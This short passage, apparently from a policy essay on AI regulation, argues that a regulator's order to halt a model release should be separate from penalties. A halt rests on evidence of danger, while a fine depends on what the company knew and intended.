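The solution is to separate stopping a release from punishing anyone for it. A fine should reflect what the company knew and intended, which may take years to establish. An order to halt needs only good evidence of danger, so it works equally well whether a manager is knowingly risking other people's safety or honestly believes there is no risk. The regulator can use the delay to run its own tests, question the staff and decide how far up the pyramid to go. If the model turns out to be safe, the developer will have lost some weeks of sales.
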